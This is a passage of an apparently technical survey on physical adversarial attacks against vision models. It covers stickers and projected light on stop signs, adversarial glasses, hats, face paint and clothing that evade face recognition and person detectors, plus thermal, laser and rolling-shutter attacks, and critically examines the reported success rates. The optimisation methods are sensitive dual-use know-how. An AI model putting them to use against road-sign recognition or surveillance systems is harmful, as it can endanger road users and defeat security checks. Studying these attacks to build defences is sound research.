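For a solid object, the transformation t is a rendering program that wraps the pattern around a three-dimensional model and draws it from a random angle. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised for the label "rifle" and a baseball optimised for "espresso", then took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as perhaps the first adversarial texture on a complex shape. The classifier assigned the target label to 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball ones. Most of the remaining photographs were also mislabelled. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster".

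The turtle shows that adversarial patterns can work from a wide range of angles. It is weaker evidence about distance, which was the main point of the stop-sign experiment. The simulated camera's distance varied by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a car approaching a sign from 30 m to 10 m cuts its distance by a factor of three. The target was also a classifier, not a detector. EOT does not guarantee that a pattern will work from views outside the chosen distribution, and if the attacker makes the distribution too wide, there may be no pattern that works across all of it.

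### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Attackers often add two penalties to the EOT objective. The non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their adversarial glasses, discourages colours that the printer can't reproduce. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, write it as

$$\text{NPS}(p)=\sum_{c\in R(p)}\;\prod_{q\in Q}|c-q| ,$$

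where R(p) is the set of colours in the pattern and Q the set of printable ones. If a colour c is printable, one of the differences is zero, so the whole product is zero. With printable greys of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a grey of 0.8 adds nothing to the score, a grey of 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and pure white adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The product of distances can become too small when the palette is large. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours adds only 0.5³⁰, about a billionth, although the printer can't reproduce it. Using only the distance to the nearest printable colour avoids this problem.

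Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j})^2+(p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j})^2}.$$

In a row of eight pixels, an alternation of black and white has seven jumps, while four black pixels followed by four white ones have a single jump. The penalty steers the optimisation towards broad areas of colour, which survive blur and distance better than fine detail. With both penalties, the attacker solves

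$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(f(t(p)),y^*)\big]+\alpha\,\text{NPS}(p)+\beta\,\text{TV}(p),$$

where J is now the error relative to the target label, and α and β set how much attack strength to give up for printability and smoothness.

The distribution T can also include colour error. Athalye and colleagues used random colour shifts instead of a list of printable colours because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

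### One patch for any scene

The turtle's texture works only on the turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over background photographs as well as views, to make a patch that works in scenes its makers have never seen. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the photograph x with the patch p pasted at location l after the transformation t. They solved

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(y^*\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

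In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. "Adversarial Patch" attributes this to the classifier having to give a single label to a photograph that may show several things. The network therefore learns to find the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one.

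Brown and colleagues measured success rates only digitally, by pasting patches at random positions into 400 photographs for each patch size. They optimised one patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth, where it needed to cover much more of the image than an attack fitted to a single picture. A picture of a real toaster did far worse than the patch, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding a toaster to the image. They also tested a printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not used, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the frame. They suggest that this may be because they had not optimised it for printing.

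### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues altered real road signs in a way that drivers might ignore. They designed the pattern using photographs of actual signs at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as computed changes, because they reasoned that simulation alone may miss physical effects. A mask confined the pattern to chosen areas of the sign. To place the mask, they first optimised a pattern over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then recomputed the pattern inside black and white rectangles at those places to make it resemble graffiti.

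The researchers trained two sign classifiers for the test, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign.

| Attack | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
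| Stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% of frames |
| Stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% of frames |

These rates are high enough to defeat a simple majority vote over the classifications made during the whole approach to the sign. They don't contradict the stop-sign experiment, because that experiment mainly tested a detector. Eykholt and colleagues tested classifiers on images already cropped to the sign, so something else had to find the sign first. They also had complete knowledge of both networks.

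The black and white rectangles cover part of the word "STOP", but a sticker on a road sign has to stay unnoticed for days or weeks. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead put the pattern around the sign's edge, leaving the numbers and arrows visible. A segmentation network traces the sign's outline, and a generator network fills a band along it with a pattern that matches the background in colour, texture and level of detail. Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% and say that printed versions remained effective at different distances and angles. The 90% is their best case under a limited number of queries, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical printed sign would fool a car. The attack again targets a sign classifier.

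### Why detectors are harder to fool

To fool a detector such as Faster R-CNN, an attacker has to change many predictions rather than the single one a classifier makes. Faster R-CNN first proposes many regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Several regions of different sizes and shapes usually cover the same sign, and the detector still finds the sign if it confidently classifies any one of them as a stop sign. If a pattern had an independent 95% chance of working on each of 20 regions, it would work on all 20 only 36% of the time. The true figure would be higher because real regions overlap, so their errors tend to coincide.

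Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, therefore averaged the error over the regions as well as over the views. If r₁, …, r_m are the regions proposed for a view t(p), and f(r_i) is the classification of region i, the attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(f(r_i),y^*)\Big]+c\,\|p-p_0\|_2^2 ,$$

where p₀ is the ordinary sign. A smaller c allows a stronger and more visible pattern. The detector discards overlapping regions in a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers got around this by running the first stage, treating the surviving regions as fixed while they updated the pattern, and then running it again.

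They changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters alone so that people could still read it. They thought an earlier altered sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect was hard even for people to see, because its pattern was very large and it contrasted poorly with its background.

Chen and colleagues photographed their printed signs indoors from 5 to 40 feet (about 1.5 to 12 m) away and from up to 60° to the side. With the most visible pattern, the detector's most confident detection was "person" in 87% of cases. They ignored detections below 30% confidence instead of the usual 50%, which they describe as stricter for an attacker. The lower threshold makes it harder to hide the stop sign, but it also makes it easier to produce a "person" detection, since one with 35% confidence counts as a success. They also filmed the signs through the windscreen of a moving car and report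 that the patterns consistently fooled the detector.

Chen and colleagues showed that a printed sign can fool a detector from many positions. They optimised over many views, attacked all the regions together and chose target labels whose objects resemble a stop sign in size and shape, so the result doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

### Separating the causes from the air

Researchers have also put patterns on vehicles to fool drone cameras. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) varied several of the suspected causes one at a time. Their decal is a flat print for a vehicle's roof or cargo bed, seen from almost directly above. They optimised it against one detector and one segmentation network, tested it on eleven networks in rendered images, and then printed it.

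The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then optimised decals with two palettes, running each three times with otherwise identical settings. One palette was spread evenly over the colours a screen can show, and the other was taken from the measured printed colours.

Printable colours raised the attack's success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% on the segmentation network DeepLabv3 and clearly raised it on two others. They lowered it by 12 percentage points on a segmentation network that takes a written description of its target, and also made two of the four detectors harder to fool. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that a duller or smaller palette helps by keeping the optimisation away from detail that the camera would lose, but eleven more decals supported neither explanation.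 Three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and similar saturation had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on one network, so the choice of hues matters. They optimised each of these decals only once, and don't know why some hues work better.

**The presence of an object.** The researchers repeated every test with an ordinary decal of the same size. Across the four detectors, the optimised decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary one in 1.1% to 4.9%. The ordinary decal therefore accounts for about a third to nine-tenths of the raw success rate, depending on the detector. The researchers put the lower end at half, but their figures for Faster R-CNN give a lower share. This is another reason to distrust success rates reported without a control.

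A pattern designed to work across many images is less effective on each one than a pattern fitted to that image. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate decal to each of 24 images, without limits on its colours, and the segmentation network failed to identify the vehicle in all 24. A single decal optimised over 855 images succeeded on 58.3% of the same 24. The difference was greater outside the area the decal covered, where the fitted decals removed 47.0% of the pixels labelled as vehicle and the general one removed 6.5%. This helps explain why published pictures of patch attacks can suggest a stronger effect than general-purpose patches achieve.

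Seen from almost directly above, the decal with measured inks succeeded in 69.1% of cases at altitudes of 19 to 30 m but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Across all altitudes, the rate fell from 28.9% within 10° of vertical to zero beyond 60°. The researchers had optimised the decal only on views within 8° of vertical, so the drop with angle also shows how quickly an EOT pattern can fail on views outside the range used to optimise it. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

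For the physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances, so that they appeared the same size in the image as full-size vehicles would. In 21 pairs of photographs at simulated altitudes within the tested range, the detector found the vehicle every time, both with and without the decal. If the decals' true success rate were r, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − r)²¹. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 13.3% on r.

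The simulated success rate was 12.1%. If that rate had carried over unchanged, 21 independent trials would still have produced no successes about 7% of the time, so the test can't show whether the attack failed to transfer. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 straight failures. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials would be.

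Other aerial tests gave mixed results. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues installed printed patches on and around real cars, allowed for the atmosphere and the observer's distance, and found that the attack carried over to the physical setting. Hartnett and colleagues found overhead attacks much harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested, and Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. Du and colleagues' result shows that such an attack is possible, but the other two give reason to doubt that digital success rates predict physical ones.

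### Moving vehicles and unknown models

A still photograph has no motion blur and doesn't show how recognition changes from frame to frame. In a moving car, the timing of the failures matters as well as their number. At 15 metres per second, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 m to stop, not counting any delay before it brakes. If stickers stop the network from recognising a stop sign in 85% of frames, but the other 15% come when the car is 30 m away, the car has room to stop, provided that its software stores the detection. If those frames come only within the last 10 m, it doesn't have room, even though the attack's success rate is the same. The drive-by tests of Eykholt and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues include motion, but in both the researchers ran a network on recorded video, and its output didn't control the car.

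Most of these experiments also gave the attacker full access to the target network, and Chen and colleagues left open whether their method could work without it. The evidence from networks not used in the optimisation is uneven, and none of it comes from the sign readers in commercial cars. With measured inks, Shrestha and colleagues' decals succeeded in 77.5% of cases on one such network, DeepLabv3, compared with 17.3% for the ordinary decal, but in only 1.7% on another, SegFormer-B2. SegFormer-B2 belongs to the same family as SegFormer-B0, the segmentation network that the researchers attacked directly, so belonging to the same family was again a poor guide to transfer.

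## Experiments with patterns worn on the face and body

A worn pattern has to work even though people differ from one another, turn their heads and wear cloth that folds, whereas stop signs are flat, rigid and almost identical. The pattern often also has to work in front of a camera that the wearer knows nothing about.

### Glasses

Dodging and impersonation lead to different optimisation problems. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, formulated both for a pattern r printed on the front of a pair of glasses. Let X be a set of photographs of the wearer, c the wearer's own identity, t somebody else's, and J the network's error relative to a given label. The impersonator and the dodger solve, respectively,

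$$\min_r\sum_{x\in X}J(f(x+r),t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_r\sum_{x\in X}J(f(x+r),c),$$

with added penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes of colour. Summing over many photographs makes the pattern less dependent on one pose or expression. Dodging is easier because any other identity will do. If the network knows 143 people, the dodger has 142 acceptable answers and the impersonator has one.

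The researchers first altered whole faces in image files, changing each pixel value by only 1.7 on average, and the attack succeeded every time. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would obscure such small changes. They therefore restricted the pattern to the eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and allowed large changes there.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of a camera at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers knew the weights of the two target networks, which could recognise 10 and 143 people, including the wearers. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90, chosen to keep false matches rare.

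| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each wearer had a different, randomly chosen target on each network, and some pairings of wearer and target were much harder than others. Wearer C's first pair of dodging glasses failed against the smaller network in every photograph. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to reach the rates in the table.

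The 30 to 50 photographs in each session show how reliably a pair of glasses worked for one person, but not how many people it could work for. If such glasses worked for a share q of the population, all three wearers would succeed with probability q³, which is still 5% when q is 37%. The perfect dodging results on the larger network are therefore compatible with an attack that fails for most people.

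The team also used queries to attack a commercial face recognition service that had learned to recognise the same ten people, submitting only image files. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. Randomly coloured glasses were enough for dodging on several images, so success at dodging this service is weak evidence that optimisation helped. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the team later trained a generator network to produce the frames and reported that they were more robust and less conspicuous.

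### Hats and face paint

Many face recognition systems compare photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of people. They convert each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity between two embeddings. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. To dodge recognition, an attacker has to keep the similarity between their new photograph and their stored one below that threshold.

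Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, did this with a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. They simulated the sticker's curve as a parabolic surface, z = ax², tilted it to match the hat and varied both the curvature and the tilt during optimisation. They then minimised

$$\cos(e_x,e_a)+\lambda\,\text{TV},$$

where e_x is the embedding of the face with the sticker, e_a that of an ordinary photograph of the same person, and TV the smoothness penalty. The sticker worked best as low on the forehead as possible, and the finished patterns often resembled raised eyebrows.

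Ten people aged 5 to 36 each wore a hat with their own sticker against ArcFace, then the best public face recognition model. Compared with the same hat without a sticker, similarity fell by more than 0.5 for most of them. The two smaller drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it depends on the threshold, which for ArcFace ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 according to how many false matches the system's owner tolerates. With the sticker, nine of the ten people had a similarity of at most 0.2 and would have evaded recognition at any threshold in that range, although at the strictest thresholds the plain hat might have been enough.

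Those photographs were all full-face and evenly lit. Four of the ten people also posed with their heads tilted or turned and under three kinds of lighting. The stickers still lowered the similarity, but by less as the head leaned back and the sticker took up less of the image. The stickers also had a weaker effect on face recognition models other than the one used to design them.

A larger experiment used face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, searched for stripes or chevrons defined only by their colours, width and angle, so that someone could paint them on any face in five to ten minutes. They painted 20 participants, took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and measured how accurately ten networks matched photographs of the same person. The table gives results for five of the networks and the mean of all ten. Lower values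 mean a stronger attack.

| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Optimised chevrons | Optimised stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 62.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| TransFace (a transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
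| Mean of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

Optimisation clearly helped, since the networks' scores fell by about 5 points on average with the random pattern and 19 with the chevrons. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers resist the paint better than convolutional networks. All three transformers stayed above 90%, but the chevrons least affected IResNet18, a small convolutional network. The networks also differ in their training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture.

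Before painting anyone, the researchers used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs. On those images, the chevrons lowered mean accuracy to 26.2% and the stripes to 69.3%. The patterns ranked in the same order on real faces, but the gap between chevrons and stripes was less than 3 percentage points, compared with 43 on the generated images.

The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day for each participant, which makes recognition easier. Street cameras usually take poorer photographs, and their software may compare each face with millions of others, so the paint could be more effective there. Several participants reported that their phones no longer recognised them, though the researchers did not measure this. The paint is conspicuous, and the researchers note that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

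### Hiding a person behind a board

A person detector doesn't identify anyone, so the attacker's aim is a hiding attack. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. Their target was YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a separate score for each class. If sᵢ is the objectness of box i, they solved

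$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\max_i s_i(t(p))\big]+\alpha\,\text{NPS}(p)+\beta\,\text{TV}(p).$$

The optimisation minimised the highest score because when that score is below the detector's threshold, all the others are too. It used photographs of many people, with the patch placed at the centre of each detected person and slightly rotated, resized and relit.

In tests on image files, the patch trained to minimise the objectness score worked best. With it, the detector found 26.5% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 39.3% for a patch that minimised the product of the objectness and person scores, 77.6% for one that minimised the person score alone, and 87.1% for a patch of random noise. Lowering the person score tends to make the detector report a different object instead. One such patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

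Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it generally worked well when held in the right place. They gave no success rate for the printed patch, so the measurements in this influential experiment are all digital. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Cloth that folds

A board stays flat, but a printed T-shirt wrinkles differently with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, modelled these changes with a thin-plate spline, a smooth mapping named after the way a thin metal sheet bends. They filmed people walking in a T-shirt with a printed checkerboard and located its corners in each frame. From the corners' movement between two frames, the spline estimates the movement of every other point. For a point p = (u, v) and corners q₁, …, q_n, the horizontal shift is

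$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1u+a_2v+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\|p-q_i\|),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r,$$

and a second set of coefficients gives the vertical shift. The first three terms describe shifting, stretching and slanting of the whole cloth, and the sum adds the local bending. The researchers included these measured deformations among the random views in EOT, so the optimisation favoured a pattern that works in many states of folding.

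They then printed the patterns on T-shirts and filmed people walking in them. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found a companion in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where the detector was failing regardless of the pattern.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
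| Made with the held-board method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Made without the fold model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Made with the fold model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the folds raised the success rate of the worn shirts by about 20 percentage points. The best pattern's success rate was still lower on a worn shirt than in simulation, by 17 points against YOLOv2 and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. The rate was 63% for a person running on the spot and 32% for a person sitting, whose body hides more of the pattern.

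The shirt worked well up to 20° to the side and up to 4 m away. At 30° its success dropped sharply, although a flat pattern viewed from that angle loses only 13% of its apparent width. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to part of the pattern disappearing from view. Beyond 7 m, the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. Given these limits, the shirt would work better against a camera at a doorway than one high on a building.

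The detectors ignored anything below 70% confidence, which made the attack easier than it would have been at the 40% threshold used by Thys and colleagues. They are also old, as Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv2 from 2017. A shirt designed for one detector succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of digital tests. A shirt designed for both with the min-max method succeeded in 53% of digital tests on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN.

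### A pattern that works from any side

Clothing folds, and a patch printed on the chest also goes out of view when the wearer turns round. Covering the whole garment with copies of the patch doesn't fully solve this, because the camera may capture pieces of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. Their solution is a texture in which every piece of a certain size is adversarial on its own.

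They first trained a generator network that turns a grid of random numbers into a texture. It applies the same operation at every position, so it can produce cloth of any size, and no part of the cloth is special. They then searched for the best small grid to repeat. If the optimisation used only complete copies of this grid, the pattern might fail across the seams. The researchers instead treated opposite edges as joined, which turns the square into the surface of a ring, or torus. For a grid z of L by L cells, a window starting at row i and column j contains

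$$z_{(i+a)\bmod L,\;(j+b)\bmod L}\qquad a,b=0,1,2,\dots$$

In toroidal cropping, a window that runs past one edge of the grid continues from the opposite edge. If the grid is eight cells wide (L = 8), for example, a five-cell window starting at column 6 takes columns 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2. The optimisation draws such windows at random, generates the texture for each and lowers the detector's confidence, so the seams are optimised along with the rest of the pattern. The attacker can then repeat the grid over any length of cloth.

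The team made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in a full circle in front of a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The team reports that the clothes significantly lowered the performance of several detectors. Filming the sides and back as well makes this a fairer test than filming only the front, but the camera was normally only 2 m away, closer than most surveillance cameras. The frames also come from just six videos.

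### Patterns that look like ordinary clothes

The textures described so far are hard for a passer-by to miss. One way to make them less conspicuous is to use a generator network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. According to Wei, Tang and colleagues, one attack on person detectors searches the pictures that the networks BigGAN and StyleGAN can produce. The attacker leaves the generator G unchanged and adjusts only its input z, so the patch G(z) continues to look like a natural image. This restricts the search. If L(p) is the detector's confidence in the person when they wear pattern p, then

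$$\min_z L(G(z))\;\geq\;\min_p L(p),$$

because every picture the generator can produce is also available to an attacker without one. In principle, a natural appearance can therefore never make the strongest possible attack stronger.

In simulation, Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised face-paint chevrons on TransFace, once with unrestricted colours and once with a restricted set of reference colours. The restriction weakened the attack, raising the accuracy of four face recognition networks by 30 to 49 points. For chevrons optimised on a FaceNet network, it raised accuracy by 3 to 34 points.

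Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, chose camouflage, which people already wear. Their method, AdvCaT, builds the texture from a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells according to the nearest of a set of points. Moving the points changes the shapes of the blotches. Each blotch must have one colour from a fixed palette, but a jump from green to brown has no usable gradient. The method therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which blends the colours with weights

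$$w_k=\frac{\exp((\log\pi_k+g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau)},$$

where π_k is the current preference for colour k, g_k is random noise and τ controls how close the blend is to a single colour. Without the noise, preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a blend in those proportions at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.25 the first colour has a weight of 94%.

The researchers optimised the texture on three-dimensional models of clothed people, then sewed T-shirts and trousers with that texture. They report high success rates against several detectors from more than one viewing angle.

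Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, assemble camouflage from small tiles, so the optimisation can adjust both the local patterns and their arrangement. They report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, higher than that of earlier methods. They also made the camouflage into clothing that they say worked at various distances and angles, but the 86.2% may not apply to the worn garment. The DAP patch's digital result against YOLOv7, a much newer detector than YOLOv2, may not apply to a worn patch either.

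### Thermal cameras

At night, many surveillance systems use thermal cameras, which form images from the heat objects give off. Printed colours mostly disappear in these images, so the attacker has to make a pattern of warm and cool areas. The heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so clothing at 33 °C (306 K) radiates (306/293)⁴ ≈ 1.19 times as much as a similar surface at 20 °C (293 K). This kind of contrast makes a person stand out.

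To fool a thermal camera, an attacker can add heat or block it. Small bulbs appear as bright spots, while insulating material appears as a dark area on a warm body because its outer surface stays near air temperature. Heat spreads through cloth, which limits how fine the pattern can be. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists bulbs, infrared clothing, patches with optimised shapes, and simple blocks and curves among the published designs.

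Some systems pair a visible-light camera with a thermal one. If either camera can raise the alarm, the attacker has to fool both. For example, an attack that succeeds in 80% of visible frames and 70% of thermal ones would hide the wearer from both cameras in only 56% of frames, if its successes against the two cameras were independent. The same object must also have the right colours for one camera and the right temperatures for the other.

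In their survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues report that Xingxing Wei and colleagues (2023) showed this is physically possible with a unified patch. The survey also describes clothing by Long and colleagues (2026) that can look harmless until the wearer activates it with heat. It gives no success rates for any of these designs, so it supports the claim that they can work but can't be used to compare their strength with that of printed clothes.

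### Tracking and re-identification

Surveillance systems often track people as well as detect them. A tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame, matches new detections to those predictions and keeps a person's identity for a while after detection fails. Suppose it keeps the identity for 30 frames, or one second of video. To break the track by hiding, the wearer must go undetected for 30 frames in a row. The T-shirt evades detection in 57% of frames, so the chance of this would be about one in 20 million if frames were independent. The true chance is much higher, because pose and distance change slowly and missed detections therefore come in runs, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

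Attackers can also target a tracker's matching step. If two people cross paths and the tracker swaps their identities, the mistake can persist after the pattern has left the view, so the attack needs to work only briefly. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe PapMOT (Long and colleagues, 2024) as a printable patch designed to disrupt identities in this way. They argue that such errors often matter more in practice than a missed detection in a single frame, but note that researchers have published fewer attacks on multi-object trackers than on detectors.

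Re-identification extends the problem to several cameras. The system compares embeddings of a person's whole appearance to decide whether someone seen by camera A is the same person later seen by camera B. A dodger would need a pattern p that makes the two views look unrelated:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e(x_A(p)),e(x_B(p)))\big],$$

where x_A(p) and x_B(p) are images of the wearer from the two cameras. The wearer has the same garment on in both, and an unusual garment is a strong clue that the images show the same person. Dela Cruz and colleagues' survey describes no physical test of such an attack. A shirt that hides its wearer from the detector in most frames could even make the remaining frames easier to link.

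## Experiments with light, lenses and laser scanners

An attacker can leave an object unmarked and instead shine light on it, interfere with the camera that photographs it, or send false signals to a sensor that measures its distance. Many of these attacks stop as soon as the attacker switches something off, whereas a sticker stays on a sign until someone notices it. They also depend much more than printed patterns do on conditions such as the brightness of the day.

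### Projected light

A projector can add light to a surface but can't remove any. Gnanasambandam and colleagues (2021) modelled the path from projector to camera, for each point on the surface, as

$$y=V\,M(x)+b ,$$

where x is the colour sent to the projector, M the projector's uneven response to it, V a matrix describing how the surface and the camera mix red, green and blue, and b the point's appearance under the ambient light. Red paint reflects little blue, for example, so blue light hardly changes it. An ordinary digital attack ignores all this and fails when projected. With the model built into the optimisation, the team made classifiers mislabel real three-dimensional objects in a lit room.

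Ambient light limits how much a projector can brighten a sign. A projector that puts 500 lux on a sign can double its brightness in a room lit at 500 lux. Under an overcast sky at 10,000 lux, it adds 5%. In direct sun at 100,000 lux, it adds only 0.5%, which raises a pixel value of 200 by about 1.

*SLAP* (2020) describes a projected pattern that hides a stop sign from the detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN and makes the sign classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN misclassify it. The optimisation used EOT over changes in brightness, angle and size. The attack succeeded in up to 99% of cases in dim surroundings. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, it succeeded in over 77% when the camera was in a moving vehicle on a private road. Defences built for printed patches did not stop it. Retraining the network on projected patterns made the attack less effective but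 also reduced the network's accuracy.

### Beams, shadows and infrared

A laser beam needs less preparation than a projected image. Duan and colleagues (2021) shone one across objects and reported that classifiers mislabelled them in every indoor test and in 77% of outdoor ones. But an attacker can adjust only a few properties of a beam, such as its colour, width and angle. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) argues that EOT helps lasers less than it helps patches, because with so few possible beams, a single one is unlikely to work from every view. To address this, the attack repeatedly estimates the approaching vehicle's view and changes the beam accordingly. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, note that constant adjustment made earlier laser attacks difficult to use in real time, and propose a real-time defence.

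The triangular shadow on a road sign removes light instead of adding it. Zhong and colleagues (2022), who designed this attack, report success rates of 98.2% and 90.5% on digital images from two collections of signs. When a moving camera filmed a real sign, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. It needs strong light from one direction, so it fails under an overcast sky. The sun's direction also changes by up to 15° an hour, which can move the shadow of a card held 1 m from the sign by about 27 cm, over a third of the width of a typical stop sign.

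Other attackers reflect sunlight onto the sign with a mirror, through a coloured sheet cut to a chosen shape. RFLA (2023) reports success rates above 99% for this method in digital tests. On a street, the attacker also has to aim the mirror, and an error of 1° in its angle moves the beam by 2°, or 17 cm at a distance of 5 m.

Drivers can in principle see all of these patterns, but not near-infrared light, which silicon camera sensors detect. Most cameras therefore have a filter that blocks it, though some omit the filter to work better at night. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) tested infrared laser reflections on traffic signs with four unfiltered cameras and two kinds of sign recogniser. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials indoors with a stationary camera and in at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle. It would have little effect on a camera with a good infrared filter.

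### Attacks on image capture

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the sensor one after another. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, some rows record it when it is bright and others when it is dim, and the picture has stripes. With a flicker period T and a delay t between rows, each bright and dark pair of stripes is T/t rows high. The exposure time e matters too, because each row averages the light it receives. For a lamp whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave, the contrast of the stripes shrinks by the factor

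$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi e/T)}{\pi e/T}\right| .$$

An exposure of half a period keeps 64% of the contrast, and an exposure of a whole period removes the stripes completely.

Sayles and colleagues (2021) lit objects with a flickering lamp, which produced stripes in the camera's image. The stripes made a classifier give the label the attacker chose, with success rates of up to 84%. The lamp has to supply much of the light on the object, so the attack is weaker in a bright room. Köhler and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit by shining a flickering laser into the camera, and hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise have found. Neither method produces stripes in a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all its rows at once.

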